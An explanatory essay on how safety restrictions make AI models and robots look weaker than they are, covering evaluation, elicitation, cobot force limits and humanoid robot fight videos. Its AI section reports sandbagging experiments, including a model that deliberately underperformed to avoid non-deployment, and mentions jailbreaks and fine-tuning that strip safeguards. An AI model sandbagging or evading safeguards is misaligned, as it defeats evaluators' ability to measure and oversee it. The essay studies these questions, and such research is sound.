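# Weakening AI systems and robots for safety, and what their performance then shows

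## How a safety restriction hides what a system can do

Capability suppression means deliberately making a system less able to do something, as a safety measure. Robot makers cap how hard a machine can push. AI companies train a model to be worse at hacking, or put a filter in front of it. These restrictions can mislead anyone who later judges the system by its performance. Suppose an engineer programs a strong robot never to push harder than a gentle nudge, because it will work next to people, and someone then enters it in a shoving match. The robot loses, and an onlooker who doesn't know about the cap concludes that it is weak. That conclusion may be badly wrong, since the same motors could knock the opponent over if someone changed one number in the program.

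The cap is a restriction, meaning the specific thing that weakens the system. The robot's observed performance is what it did in the match with the cap in force, and its unrestricted capability is the most it could do with the cap removed. The onlooker drew a conclusion about the robot's unrestricted capability from its observed performance.

Cognitive scientists have an older version of this distinction, between competence (an underlying capacity) and performance (how that capacity shows on a given occasion). In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply it to AI by defining a capability as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents. Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will make mistakes in a badly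 lit room, but we wouldn't say he has lost his skill, and the same is true of the capped robot.

### Where the restriction sits

A developer can put a restriction in the hardware, the control software, the model's training, or the filters and access rules around the model. Some of these restrictions are much easier to undo than others.

A designer can restrict a robot's hardware by choosing a small motor. That robot really is weak, and making it strong would mean taking it apart and replacing the motor. If the designer instead caps a strong motor in the control software, an onlooker who judges the robot weak is further from the truth, because the strong motor is still there. Anyone with access to the controller can raise the cap, and a bug or a wrong setting can raise it by accident.

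Developers usually restrict a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce its own) during training. They adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it refuses certain requests or does badly at certain tasks. How well the restriction holds depends on who has the parameters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points to evidence that fine-tuning (further, usually short, training) easily removes current safeguards from a model whose parameters have been openly released or stolen. Someone who can only type to the model has to rely on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round the refusals.

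Filters and access rules sit outside the model. A safeguard classifier is a separate program that screens the model's inputs or outputs and blocks or redirects those it flags. An access rule determines who may use the model. The company can switch off either one without changing the model, but users generally cannot. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) recounts an extreme case. In June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, by which time the models had been unavailable for about three weeks. Their observed performance during that time was zero, which was clearly not a measure of their ability. A filter that blocks half of all requests also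 makes observed performance a poor measure of ability, but its effect is much easier to miss.

Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture. They treat content filters as test conditions, so on their view a filter never changes the model's capabilities. Training does change the parameters, however, and Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, accepts that fine-tuning therefore produces a different agent. A model that its developer trained to be worse at hacking might still have the skill without showing it, or might have lost it, and only testing can show which.

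### What an observer can infer from a result

In the simplest case a restriction is a hard ceiling. Write C for the system's unrestricted capability and L for the limit. Observed performance is then whichever is smaller:

observed performance = min(C, L)

If the engineer caps the robot at 50 newtons and a force gauge reads 50, then the robot's full strength, C, is at least 50. It could be 51 or 5,000, because the cap would produce the same reading either way. If the gauge instead reads 30 while the robot strains against a wall, the cap didn't affect the result, and C is 30. The lower reading is more informative because it gives the exact value of C instead of a lower bound.

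A result below the limit is evidence of weakness only if the task demanded full effort, as pushing against the wall did. If the robot had been pushing an empty trolley that rolls away at 30 newtons, a reading of 30 would reflect the trolley's resistance, and the observer would learn only that C is at least 30.

Restrictions on AI models are seldom such clean ceilings. A filter catches some requests and misses others, so the inference has to run on probabilities. Take an observer who gives a 50% chance that a system can do a certain task, and assume that a system without the ability always fails. Under the restriction, a capable system also fails 95% of the time. She sees one failure. Her estimate that the system is capable becomes

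(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.475 / 0.975 ≈ 49%

She has learned almost nothing. If the restriction is removed and a capable system now fails only 30% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%, so one failure cuts her estimate by more than half. Under the restriction, it would take about two dozen independent failures to lower her estimate as much. But the failures are often not independent. A filter that blocks a request today will probably block the same request tomorrow, so a hundred repeats add very little evidence to the first.

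On these assumptions, a single success would settle the matter, with or without the restriction. Real successes are a bit less conclusive, since Kevin, for example, may have seen these vases before and memorised the labels.

The onlooker at the shoving match used 30% when he should have used 95%, because nobody had told him about the cap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks evaluators to document, among other things, the system version, the environment and the procedure they used to draw out the system's abilities. Without this information, a reader cannot tell which of the two calculations to use.

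### Four explanations and two errors

When a system does poorly, a safety restriction may have held it back, or it may be unable to do the task. The task may also have required little, as when a delivery robot moves slowly because its deliveries aren't urgent. The remaining explanation is sandbagging, which is underperformance that comes from the model itself rather than from a restriction its developer declared.

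The early evidence for sandbagging is weaker than the word suggests. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, describes two of the experiments. In the first, researchers told a model to give wrong answers when right ones might provide dangerous information, and it did, which looks a lot like obedience. In the second, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be put into use if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is closer to sandbagging, though the researchers still supplied the motive. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, use the word broadly enough to include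 prompted and trained underperformance, and they recovered nearly all of the missing accuracy in eleven models with a trained-in lock.

Sandbagging is the hardest explanation to rule out, because no developer put it there and so no developer can turn it off. Mahran analyses what an evaluator can learn from behaviour alone by comparing the distinctions that the evaluator and the model can each draw. A model that can draw all of the evaluator's distinctions and more can ignore the extra ones and answer exactly as a less capable model would. If two questions look identical to the less capable model, it has to answer both alike, and an evaluator who sees the difference and asks both will catch it. Testing can therefore establish that a model draws a distinction, but can establish that it lacks one only if the model cooperates.

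The proof covers a worst case. It assumes that the model has information about how its evaluator perceives things, and it does not establish whether a real model could compute the required imitation. A declared restriction is a much easier case for the evaluator, because the developer knows where it is and can lift it.

An observer who sees a restricted system fail may wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failure on a test of some competence always means the competence is missing. They compare it to deciding that a student can't solve a problem because she can't do it in her head, when she can solve it immediately with pen and paper. Developers can also handicap a system unintentionally. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that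 evaluate AI, shows how modest handicaps in a test set-up could compound on the way to a claim that "AI can't do X". If nine features of the set-up each let through 95% of what the system can do, 63% remains. At 90% each, 39% remains. This calculation treats the nine features as independent, which *Frontier Lag* calls a simplification, since a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

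The other error is to excuse every failure as restriction. A supporter of the losing robot can claim after every defeat that it was restricted. In the numbers above, he stays at 49% even when nothing was holding the robot back and the evidence warranted 23%. Such an excuse is credible only if the person making it names the restriction and predicts what will happen without it. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case where someone did this. One team had found that people beat language models at tracking grammar through deeply nested sentences. Another researcher noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback while the models had received nothing, so he gave the models a few worked examples. The models then did as well as the people or better. If they had kept failing, the excuse would have been much less credible.

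### Two questions that need different tests

How safe a system will be in use is a different question from what it could do if the restriction failed or somebody removed it. The two are easy to confuse, and a good answer to the first can be nearly useless as an answer to the second.

To answer the first question, the tester leaves every restriction in place and uses the system as customers would, including those who mean harm. A low score on a dangerous task is then good news, whatever the reason for it. The second question requires removing the restrictions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends that testers who want an upper bound on risk use models "whose capabilities are not suppressed by mitigations". For language models, testers often use a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, and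 keeps for testing. Which question matters more depends partly on how the system is released. Users can remove the restrictions themselves from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download and retrain, so the second question is urgent as soon as the model is released.

A model with its safety restrictions removed can still do badly if the evaluator prompts it poorly. Elicitation is the work an evaluator does to get a system to show its full ability, through prompting, tools or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as encouraging the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and picking the best of several attempts. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in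 training compute would have. Riegler and colleagues cite another team's work in which the same model passed between about 20% and 80% of the tasks on a benchmark, depending on the software around it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches what likely misusers could manage. How much elicitation is enough remains an open question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that some further improvement is always possible. It uses the effort of a motivated bad actor as the standard, and argues that going well beyond this is probably a poor use of time. Even a careful unrestricted test therefore gives a lower bound on what a system can do, though usually a much higher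 one than a test with the filters on.

Neither question covers a system's propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it is free to choose. A system can be capable of something and have no propensity to do it, as with a robot that is strong enough to knock a person down but never does so unless someone commands it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) distinguishes the two by how they affect success at a task. More capability never makes success less likely, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong for the task, as when an assistant with too little caution deletes the wrong files or one with too much asks permission at every step. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes measuring propensities on their own scale, by using standing instructions to push a model from −3 to +3 on a trait and scoring its answers at each setting.

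*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* also criticizes existing propensity tests for often confusing the trait with capability or with refusals. This is a serious problem for restricted models, because refusal training changes what a model tends to do with a request but may leave the underlying skill intact. A refusal in a test is therefore decent evidence of how the released model behaves, but poor evidence of what it can do. A helpful-only model follows nearly any instruction, so it is useful for measuring what the system could do, but a bad guide to how the released version behaves when left to itself.

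## Robots built to be weak around people

Factories have traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences, because a robot strong enough to move a car door into place could crush a worker. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have also developed collaborative robots, or cobots, which share a workspace with people and may touch them. To make this contact acceptable, engineers design or program the robot to keep force and pressure on a person below set limits, a method called power and force limiting. The limits are public and the physics is fairly simple, so anyone can estimate how much the limits reduce what the robot can do.

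### Where the limits come from

In 2011, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued ISO 10218-2, its safety requirements for installing industrial robots. In 2016, it added ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification with figures for how hard a robot may press on or strike each part of the body. The committee had members from 24 countries and began work in 2010, according to *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* by A3, an American trade association for automation.

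The specification's limits come largely from experiments on pain. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces them to a project at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a measuring probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. Germany's accident insurers had also drawn up earlier recommendations on collaborative robots, which DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes as the forerunner of the specification. Because pain starts well before injury does, a robot that keeps to these limits is much weaker than it would need to be just to avoid injuring people.

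The Mainz researchers pressed slowly, but a robot that bumps into someone delivers a short blow. People tolerate a short blow better than sustained pressure, so ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice the force when contact lasts less than half a second. That factor of two was a scaling rule and was not measured for each body part. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, later tested more than 100 volunteers with a pendulum and a pressure probe, and calculated separate limits for impacts and for pinching at all 29 places on the body.

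When ISO revised ISO 10218-2 in 2025, it carried the contact limits over unchanged, as Annex M. However, only a particular application of a robot can now be certified as collaborative, not the robot itself. Zanella and colleagues explain that this changed because people had come to believe collaborative robots were safe by nature, and so took too few precautions with them. An arm that is safe with an empty gripper can still stab someone if it is holding a screwdriver.

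### From a force limit to a speed limit

A limit on force is hard to enforce because the force arises only when the robot hits someone. ISO/TS 15066 therefore converts it into a speed limit, using a simple model that treats the robot and the body part as two masses and the flesh between them as a spring.

If the spring has stiffness k, squeezing it with force F stores an energy of

E = F² / (2k)

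With F set at the force limit, E is the most energy that the collision may put into the flesh. The next step is to find how much energy a moving robot delivers. When it hits a person who is free to recoil, the flesh compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. At that instant the spring is at its tightest and the force is at its peak. Conservation of momentum gives the shared speed, and subtracting the energy that remains in the motion leaves ½μv² in the spring. Here v is the relative speed before contact and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the robot's effective mass m_R with the body part's effective mass m_H:

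μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted relative speed:

v = F / √(μk)

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the published values for each body region. For the chest, the force limit is 140 newtons, the stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre (25,000 per metre) and the effective mass is 40 kg. For the robot, the specification takes half the mass of the moving parts and adds the payload. Take an invented but ordinary arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg tool. Its effective mass is 8 + 2 = 10 kg, so μ is 400 / 50 = 8 kg, and

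E = 140² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 0.39 joules

v = 140 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.31 metres per second

For a brief impact, the force limit doubles to 280 newtons. This doubles the permitted speed to 0.63 metres per second, about half of walking pace, and quadruples the energy to 1.57 joules.

Now suppose that the motors can move the tool at 2 metres per second and someone lifts the cap. Turning the formula round gives the peak force:

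F = v√(μk) = 2 × 447 ≈ 894 newtons

The estimated force of 894 newtons is more than three times the limit for a brief impact, and the energy, 16 joules, is about ten times the limit. The capped speed therefore gave only a poor lower bound on what the arm could do. The force estimate is rough because flesh stops behaving like a spring when a blow is hard enough to damage it, but a faster arm undoubtedly hits harder, since force rises in proportion to speed and energy with its square.

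The permitted speed varies a good deal from one body region to another. These are the speeds for the same arm under the limits for sustained contact:

| Body region | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.31 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 | 0.33 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.68 |

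A robot arm is allowed to hit a hand faster than a chest because a hand is light enough to move away with the robot. The thigh is treated as having the mass of a whole person because someone who is standing can't pull their leg back from the blow.

Some of the model's assumptions are open to dispute. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes the specification as assuming a fully inelastic collision, meaning one with no bounce. Zanella and colleagues derive the same formula without this assumption, which they argue is unnecessary because the force peaks before any bounce begins. The rule for estimating the robot's effective mass is a bigger problem. They cite experiments in which it often overestimated the mass, which slows the robot more than safety requires. In some postures the rule can underestimate the mass, and the formula then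 permits too high a speed.

No cap on the robot can keep every collision under the force limit. Because v is a relative speed, a person who walks into the motionless arm at 1 metre per second meets a force of about 447 newtons in this model, which is over the limit.

### How an arm stays within its limit

A robot also has little time to react. In the spring model, the force peaks a quarter of the way through the spring's natural cycle, after (π/2)√(μ/k) seconds. For the example arm hitting a chest, that is about 28 milliseconds. A controller that brakes only after a collision will probably act too late to prevent most of the first blow, so designers have to limit that blow beforehand.

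One way to make collisions less harmful is to make the arm lighter. Halving the example arm's effective mass to 5 kg raises the permitted speed for a brief impact from 0.63 to 0.84 metres per second. Designers can also put springs and dampers in the joints, so that they give way and absorb some of the energy, or pad the outside. The speed cap must handle any risk that remains. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports measured collisions with two commercial arms, a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa. The specification's formula predicted safe speeds for the padded robots more accurately after the researchers adjusted it for the skin's softness.

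Sensors matter more after the initial impact, because a robot that has stopped moving can still press on a person. After half a second, the force limit for the chest drops from 280 newtons to 140. Torque sensors in the joints let the controller detect resistance that the robot's own movement doesn't explain, and stop or back off before the pressure builds up.

The worst case is a person pinned between the robot and a wall. The chest can't recoil, so the body's effective mass no longer reduces μ, which becomes the robot's full 10 kg. Under the limit for sustained contact, the permitted speed is 0.28 metres per second. A robot that could detect whether someone was near, and which part of the body was in the way, could slow down only when it had to. Zanella and colleagues note that most industrial installations lack this kind of sensing, partly because the technology isn't reliable enough and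 partly because smaller firms prefer something simpler and cheaper. Operators of these installations set the speed for the worst case and leave it there. If pinning is possible, the example arm then works at about a seventh of its full speed all day, even with nobody in the building.

### What the walnut showed about NEO

Not every weak robot can be explained this way. In October 2025, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tested NEO, a humanoid home robot from the company 1X. NEO failed to crack a walnut in its hand. Notebookcheck's *Humanoid home robot tested* describes this as apparently intentional, because NEO's design puts finesse and sensitivity ahead of brute force.

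That explanation is believable. NEO weighs only about 30 kg, has a textile covering, and moves its limbs with belts instead of gears. A hand that will pick up wine glasses, and might one day close on a child's fingers, doesn't need to crack nuts. Many adults can't crack a walnut in one bare hand either, so the failure doesn't show that NEO is weaker than a human. Notebookcheck also gives its maximum lift as 68 kg, more than twice its own weight. If that figure is right, the weakness is in the hand, and an onlooker can infer very little from it about the rest of the machine.

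The walnut test also can't show whether the limit comes from small finger motors or from software that restricts stronger ones. To find out, someone would have to raise the software limit, if there is one, and measure the grip with a force gauge between the fingers.

The rest of the test is harder to attribute to caution. NEO took 67 seconds to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and hand it over a few steps away, and it had the most difficulty opening the door. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reports that NEO moves slowly, sometimes falls over, and did none of the test's tasks autonomously, because a human operator was steering it.

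Neither account attributes these problems to a safety limit. A speed cap might slow the walk from the refrigerator, but it doesn't explain the trouble with the door. A safety limit wouldn't be designed to make a robot fall, since falling endangers people nearby. 1X provides its remote mode so that a person can take over tasks the robot can't yet do by itself. NEO was hardly unusual in relying on an operator. The University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, a report from a robotics trade event in May 2026, quotes an executive at a company that makes cameras for robots as saying that most of the humanoids on view were either being controlled remotely or following very specific paths and chores.

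The walnut is therefore weak evidence about NEO's strength, but the robot's reliance on an operator is fairly strong evidence that its software wasn't ready. Both conclusions apply only to the model tested, a predecessor of the one that 1X planned to release in 2026.

### A humanoid that sits down when people approach

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, unveiled a humanoid robot called Digit 5 in September 2026. Its promotional video shows the robot dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) likens this to cowering, while Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* describes it as a programmed safety response. The robot slows when someone gets close, and if the distance keeps shrinking, it stops, sits, or switches off its motors.

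Agility Robotics gives a similar account in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. The company says sensors and AI software watch continuously for people, and the robot responds by avoiding them, stopping, or going into "a seated position". A separate safety controller oversees the response and triggers it when someone is unsafely close. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), but Agility designed this one to work without them. Customers won't get early access until the first half of 2027, so most of the evidence that it works still comes from Agility.

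The robot sits down because it needs power to balance on two legs. An ordinary robot arm stays where it is when the power goes off, but cutting the power, the usual emergency measure, makes a two-legged robot fall, possibly onto someone nearby. Agility had already dealt with part of this problem on earlier models. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes an emergency stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling, and Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* adds that the system then cuts the power.

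If Digit 5, which weighs 129 kg, toppled and its centre of mass dropped by half a metre, the fall would release roughly 630 joules (129 × 9.8 × 0.5). Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but the total is about 400 times the chest limit of 1.57 joules for a brief impact, and capping the speed of the arms would not reduce it. The same drop would release about 150 joules for NEO, which weighs 30 kg. A robot that is already sitting would release much less energy because it has less far to fall.

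Unlike a fixed speed cap, Digit 5's restriction also depends on whether someone is nearby. With nobody near, the robot can repeatedly lift loads of up to 22.7 kg. It sits down when a person approaches, so it will look weaker than it is to anyone who walks up to see how strong it is.

All of these machines would lose a confrontation with a person before strength mattered. A light arm with springy joints gives way when someone shoves it, a cobot with contact sensing stops when it meets resistance, and Digit 5 sits down before anyone has touched it. None of them needs to recognise an attack, because they respond the same way to a person with raised fists as to a colleague who comes round the corner with a box.

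### Limits in the hardware and limits in software

The gearing of a robot's motors is a good example of a limit in the hardware. Most electric motors spin fast but push weakly, so engineers add gears that trade speed for force. In *Motor Physics*, Eric Jang, then at 1X, shows how this gearing increases the energy in the moving parts. A single 3 kg wheel with a lever attached, turning at 5 radians per second, has about 3 joules of kinetic energy. Two 1.5 kg wheels, with one spinning ten times faster and driving the other through a gear, move the lever exactly as before but have about 150 joules. With a gear ratio of 100, they have about 15,000. Anything that stops the lever suddenly has to absorb that energy.

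Jang points out that a video of the two versions moving freely would not show the difference between them. Neither would the ISO rule of thumb for a robot's mass, since both weigh 3 kg. Jang had an interest in the conclusion because 1X sells robots with low gear ratios, but anyone can check the arithmetic. A robot with low gearing and light limbs stays comparatively gentle whatever program it runs.

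Limits in software are cheaper and more flexible. Zanella and colleagues describe "safety filters", which sit between the program that plans a task and the motors. When the planner commands a fast movement, the filter passes on the closest command that keeps the robot within its limits. Another method gives the controller an energy budget. Once it runs out, the robot can't put more energy into its movements. In one version, the budget depends on which part of a person's body is nearest the robot.

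Software can imitate a hardware limit. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes an arm respond to a push as though it were lighter than it is, which lowers the effective mass in the formula and so raises the permitted speed. In simulations of two robots, it allowed faster movement than conventional controllers within the same limits. But the arm's actual mass doesn't change, so if the controller fails while the arm is moving at the higher speed, the arm could hit a person with its full mass.

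An update or an intruder can change any of these settings. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that researchers at the IROS 2026 robotics conference demonstrated a hacked robot attacking an imitation human hand. There is fairly little research on the problem. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

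Agility's separate safety controller is a sensible precaution because a mistake in the AI that plans the robot's work needn't disable the part that stops the robot. The separation matters more as companies let learned models control robots, since these models don't always behave the same way twice. An executive at Brain Corp, a robotics firm, told the University of Georgia's reporter that such models were nowhere near the safety levels required. A fixed cap outside the model still applies when the model behaves unpredictably, as long as nobody changes the cap.

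A tester can also lift a software limit and measure the difference. *Collaborative Robotics* (Falco, Marvel and Norcross, 2012) describes a prototype device that deforms as different body regions would and records the force when a robot hits it. A tester could run the example arm into such a device at 0.63 metres per second and again at 2 metres per second, without relying on the spring model. The soft-skin researchers did something similar with the KUKA arm, testing it with its torque limit on and off.

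### The coming standard for humanoids

ISO wrote its limits on contact force for arms on a fixed base, and no existing standard fully covers a machine that can topple over. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance, and the standard for service robots excludes industrial sites.

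The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that must actively balance, on legs or wheels. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. Because its scope is industrial, it would not cover NEO in a home. A separate international standard for legged robots is already out, but it concerns performance. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) describes tests of how well a robot handles stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot could do well on all of these tests without any limit on how hard it hits a person.

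In February 2026, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, gave a timetable for the safety standard, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish the standard around May 2028. Agility expects to have Digit 5 on general sale by the end of 2027, before the standard is due.

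## Humanoid robots in fights and accidents

Most of what the public knows about the strength of humanoid robots comes from short videos, which seem to contradict each other. Some show a child-sized machine punching the air and falling over, while others show a robot kicking a grown man to the floor. To judge a robot's unrestricted strength from such footage, a viewer would need to know what limits on force or speed were in effect, and this information is nearly always missing. The viewer would also need to know whether a person was controlling the robot, whether anyone had planned the moves, what protective gear each side wore, and who published the video.

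### Two unimpressive boxers

In May 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Unitree livestreamed what it called the world's first boxing match between humanoid robots, using four of its G1 robots, each about 1.3 metres tall. Popular Science's *In world's first humanoid boxing match, gloating robot face plants* (2025) describes a semifinal in which one robot, Silk Artisan, stumbled into the splits after a kick to the shin. Its opponent, AI Strategist, walked over, waved its arms as if in triumph, tripped over Silk Artisan's head and fell on its face. AI Strategist got up and won the bout, then won the final with a knockout in every round.

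A force limit would soften a robot's punches, but it wouldn't make the robot trip over an opponent on the floor. Human engineers were reportedly steering the robots, so the trip may have been an operator's mistake, or the robot may have failed to sense an obstacle at its feet. A cap on the leg motors could make it harder to recover from a stumble, so a restriction might have contributed to the fall. Unitree's settings for the match are not public. Unitree had less reason to weaken the robots than it would have had if they were fighting a person, though it may have wanted to limit repairs.

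A race held a month earlier suggests a simpler explanation, that humanoids in the spring of 2025 often fell over whether or not anyone had restricted them. More than 20 companies entered robots in a half-marathon in Beijing, where there was no opponent to protect. According to Popular Science, many reportedly failed to get past the starting line, one crashed into a barrier, and only six finished. The fastest robot took nearly an hour and forty minutes longer than the first human.

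AI Strategist's victory is equally poor evidence of strength. All four robots were the same model, so its knockouts probably came from a better operator or better luck. If Unitree had capped all four at the same force, AI Strategist might still have won.

Fighting is also hard for a robot for reasons that have little to do with force. Brian Machado, who runs a robotics company, told the newsletter Understanding AI that dancing is comparatively simple because "the floor doesn't do anything". An opponent moves and pushes back. A robot that gives way when someone hits it may not have been designed that way for safety. Sangbae Kim of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who developed motors with a controllable springiness that many legged robots now use, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that with conventional motors a robot "just breaks" when a learned movement goes wrong. The springiness is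 mainly there to protect the robot, and any benefit to a person it bumps into is secondary.

A G1 fought people at CES, the Las Vegas technology show, in January 2026. *What I learned from boxing a robot* (Morris, 2026) describes about four minutes in the ring with one. Only the robot wore headgear. Morris landed several solid punches, some of which made it stagger. It was terrible at protecting its head, and at one point it threw a wild combination of punches at empty air. Morris also let it hit him on the hip a few times, and he could feel the blows.

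Morris writes that the robot wasn't using all of its strength. He gives no measurement or source, and Unitree's settings for the booth are not public. He may well be right, since a company that lets visitors without helmets box a robot has a reason to limit its force. But lower force wouldn't explain the unguarded head or the punches at empty air. Those look like failures of perception or skill. Morris doesn't say whether anyone was steering the robot, so some of them may have been an operator's mistakes.

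Unitree ended the fight by having the robot lie down as if unconscious, so that the next visitor could have a turn. Someone who saw only the last ten seconds would have thought the reporter had knocked it out.

### Kicks that landed

*Video Shows Robot Attacking CEO* (Landymore, 2025) describes a clip that EngineAI, a robotics company in Shenzhen, posted on 6 December 2025 to make its T800 robot look strong. Viewers had accused the company of using computer graphics in an earlier promotion. In the clip, EngineAI's chief executive, Zhao Tongyang, wears a suit of armour and faces the robot. He backs away from one kick, but the next hits him in the torso and knocks him down. He says that anyone without the protective gear would break a bone.

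The T800 is 1.73 metres tall and weighs 75 kg, according to New Atlas' *T800 humanoid kung fu kicks its way to mass production*. EngineAI did not disclose what force or speed settings it used. Landymore notes that every stunt of this kind raises suspicions of remote control, but he doesn't establish who or what was controlling this one. If the clip is genuine, the T800 can kick at least as hard as it did there, whatever the settings were. But that kick was weaker than it looks, because knocking a person over takes surprisingly little force.

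Treat a standing man as a rigid pole that pivots at his heels, with his centre of mass at a height h of 1 metre and a distance d of 10 centimetres in front of the pivot. He topples backwards if the kick gives his centre of mass a speed of more than

v = d√(g/h) = 0.1 × √(9.8 / 1) ≈ 0.31 metres per second

If a man weighs 90 kg in his armour, a kick has to give him about 28 newton-seconds of momentum to knock him over. A push of 280 newtons for a tenth of a second would do that. A person can usually keep his balance by stepping back, but that is harder in armour.

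The momentum a blow transfers is its average force multiplied by its duration, so a much shorter blow could have the same effect. Delivering 28 newton-seconds in 5 milliseconds takes an average force of 5,600 newtons. In this model the man falls the same way after a firm shove as after a blow that might break his ribs. Ordinary video at 30 frames a second can't distinguish the two, because frames are 33 milliseconds apart and the whole contact can happen between them. A viewer who knew the frame rate and the scale could estimate the momentum from how fast Zhao moved backwards, but not the peak force.

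Viewers also overestimate what else such a robot can do. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of Agility Robotics, says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people assume a robot that dances like a person can do everything else a dancing person could. Hurst has an interest in criticising competitors, but the T800's specifications support his point. According to New Atlas, its hands can handle a load of 5 kg, about as much as a full bag of shopping.

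The smaller G1 has hurt people who had no armour. Futurism describes footage of one that lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it, but the robot fell, thrashed its limbs and hit him, making his nose bleed. Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for a rival company, Booster Robotics, blamed reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. He said Unitree had trained the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up.

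Chen has a commercial reason to criticise Unitree, but his explanation fits other videos, in which falling G1s often thrash in the same way. It is also mechanically plausible, because a robot getting up from the floor has to push against something, whereas a robot arm can stop when it meets unexpected contact. If the training included no penalty for hitting bystanders, the robot would not have learned to avoid them. Getting up may also be one of the few moments in a public show when a G1's motors work hard, since they must lift about 32 kg. A nosebleed is poor evidence of how hard the motors were working, because noses bleed easily.

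In a video reported in June 2026, what appears to be a G1 in a blue clown wig roundhouse kicks a child in the audience in the stomach, and the child doubles over. Futurism cites Shanghai Daily, which placed the incident in Xinjiang and reported no serious injury. The Futurism article implies that someone was controlling the robot remotely. If so, the operator may have triggered the kick without noticing how close the child was. The video is good evidence that the robot was unsafe near children at whatever settings it had, but weak evidence of its maximum performance.

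| Event | Force or speed settings | Remote operation | Choreography | Protective gear | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 boxing match, May 2025 | Not disclosed | Reportedly, by engineers | Some pre-programmed actions | Helmets on the robots | Unitree |
| T800 kicks Zhao, December 2025 | Not disclosed | Not stated | Not stated | Armour on Zhao | EngineAI |
| G1 boxes a reporter, January 2026 | Not disclosed | Not stated | Staged knockout | Headgear on the robot, gloves on both | The reporter |
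| G1 bloodies a man's nose | Not disclosed | Apparent operator nearby | A performance, but an unplanned fall | None reported | A man who says he works for a rival |
| G1 kicks a child, reported June 2026 | Not disclosed | Implied in press coverage | Not stated | None reported | Original poster not named |

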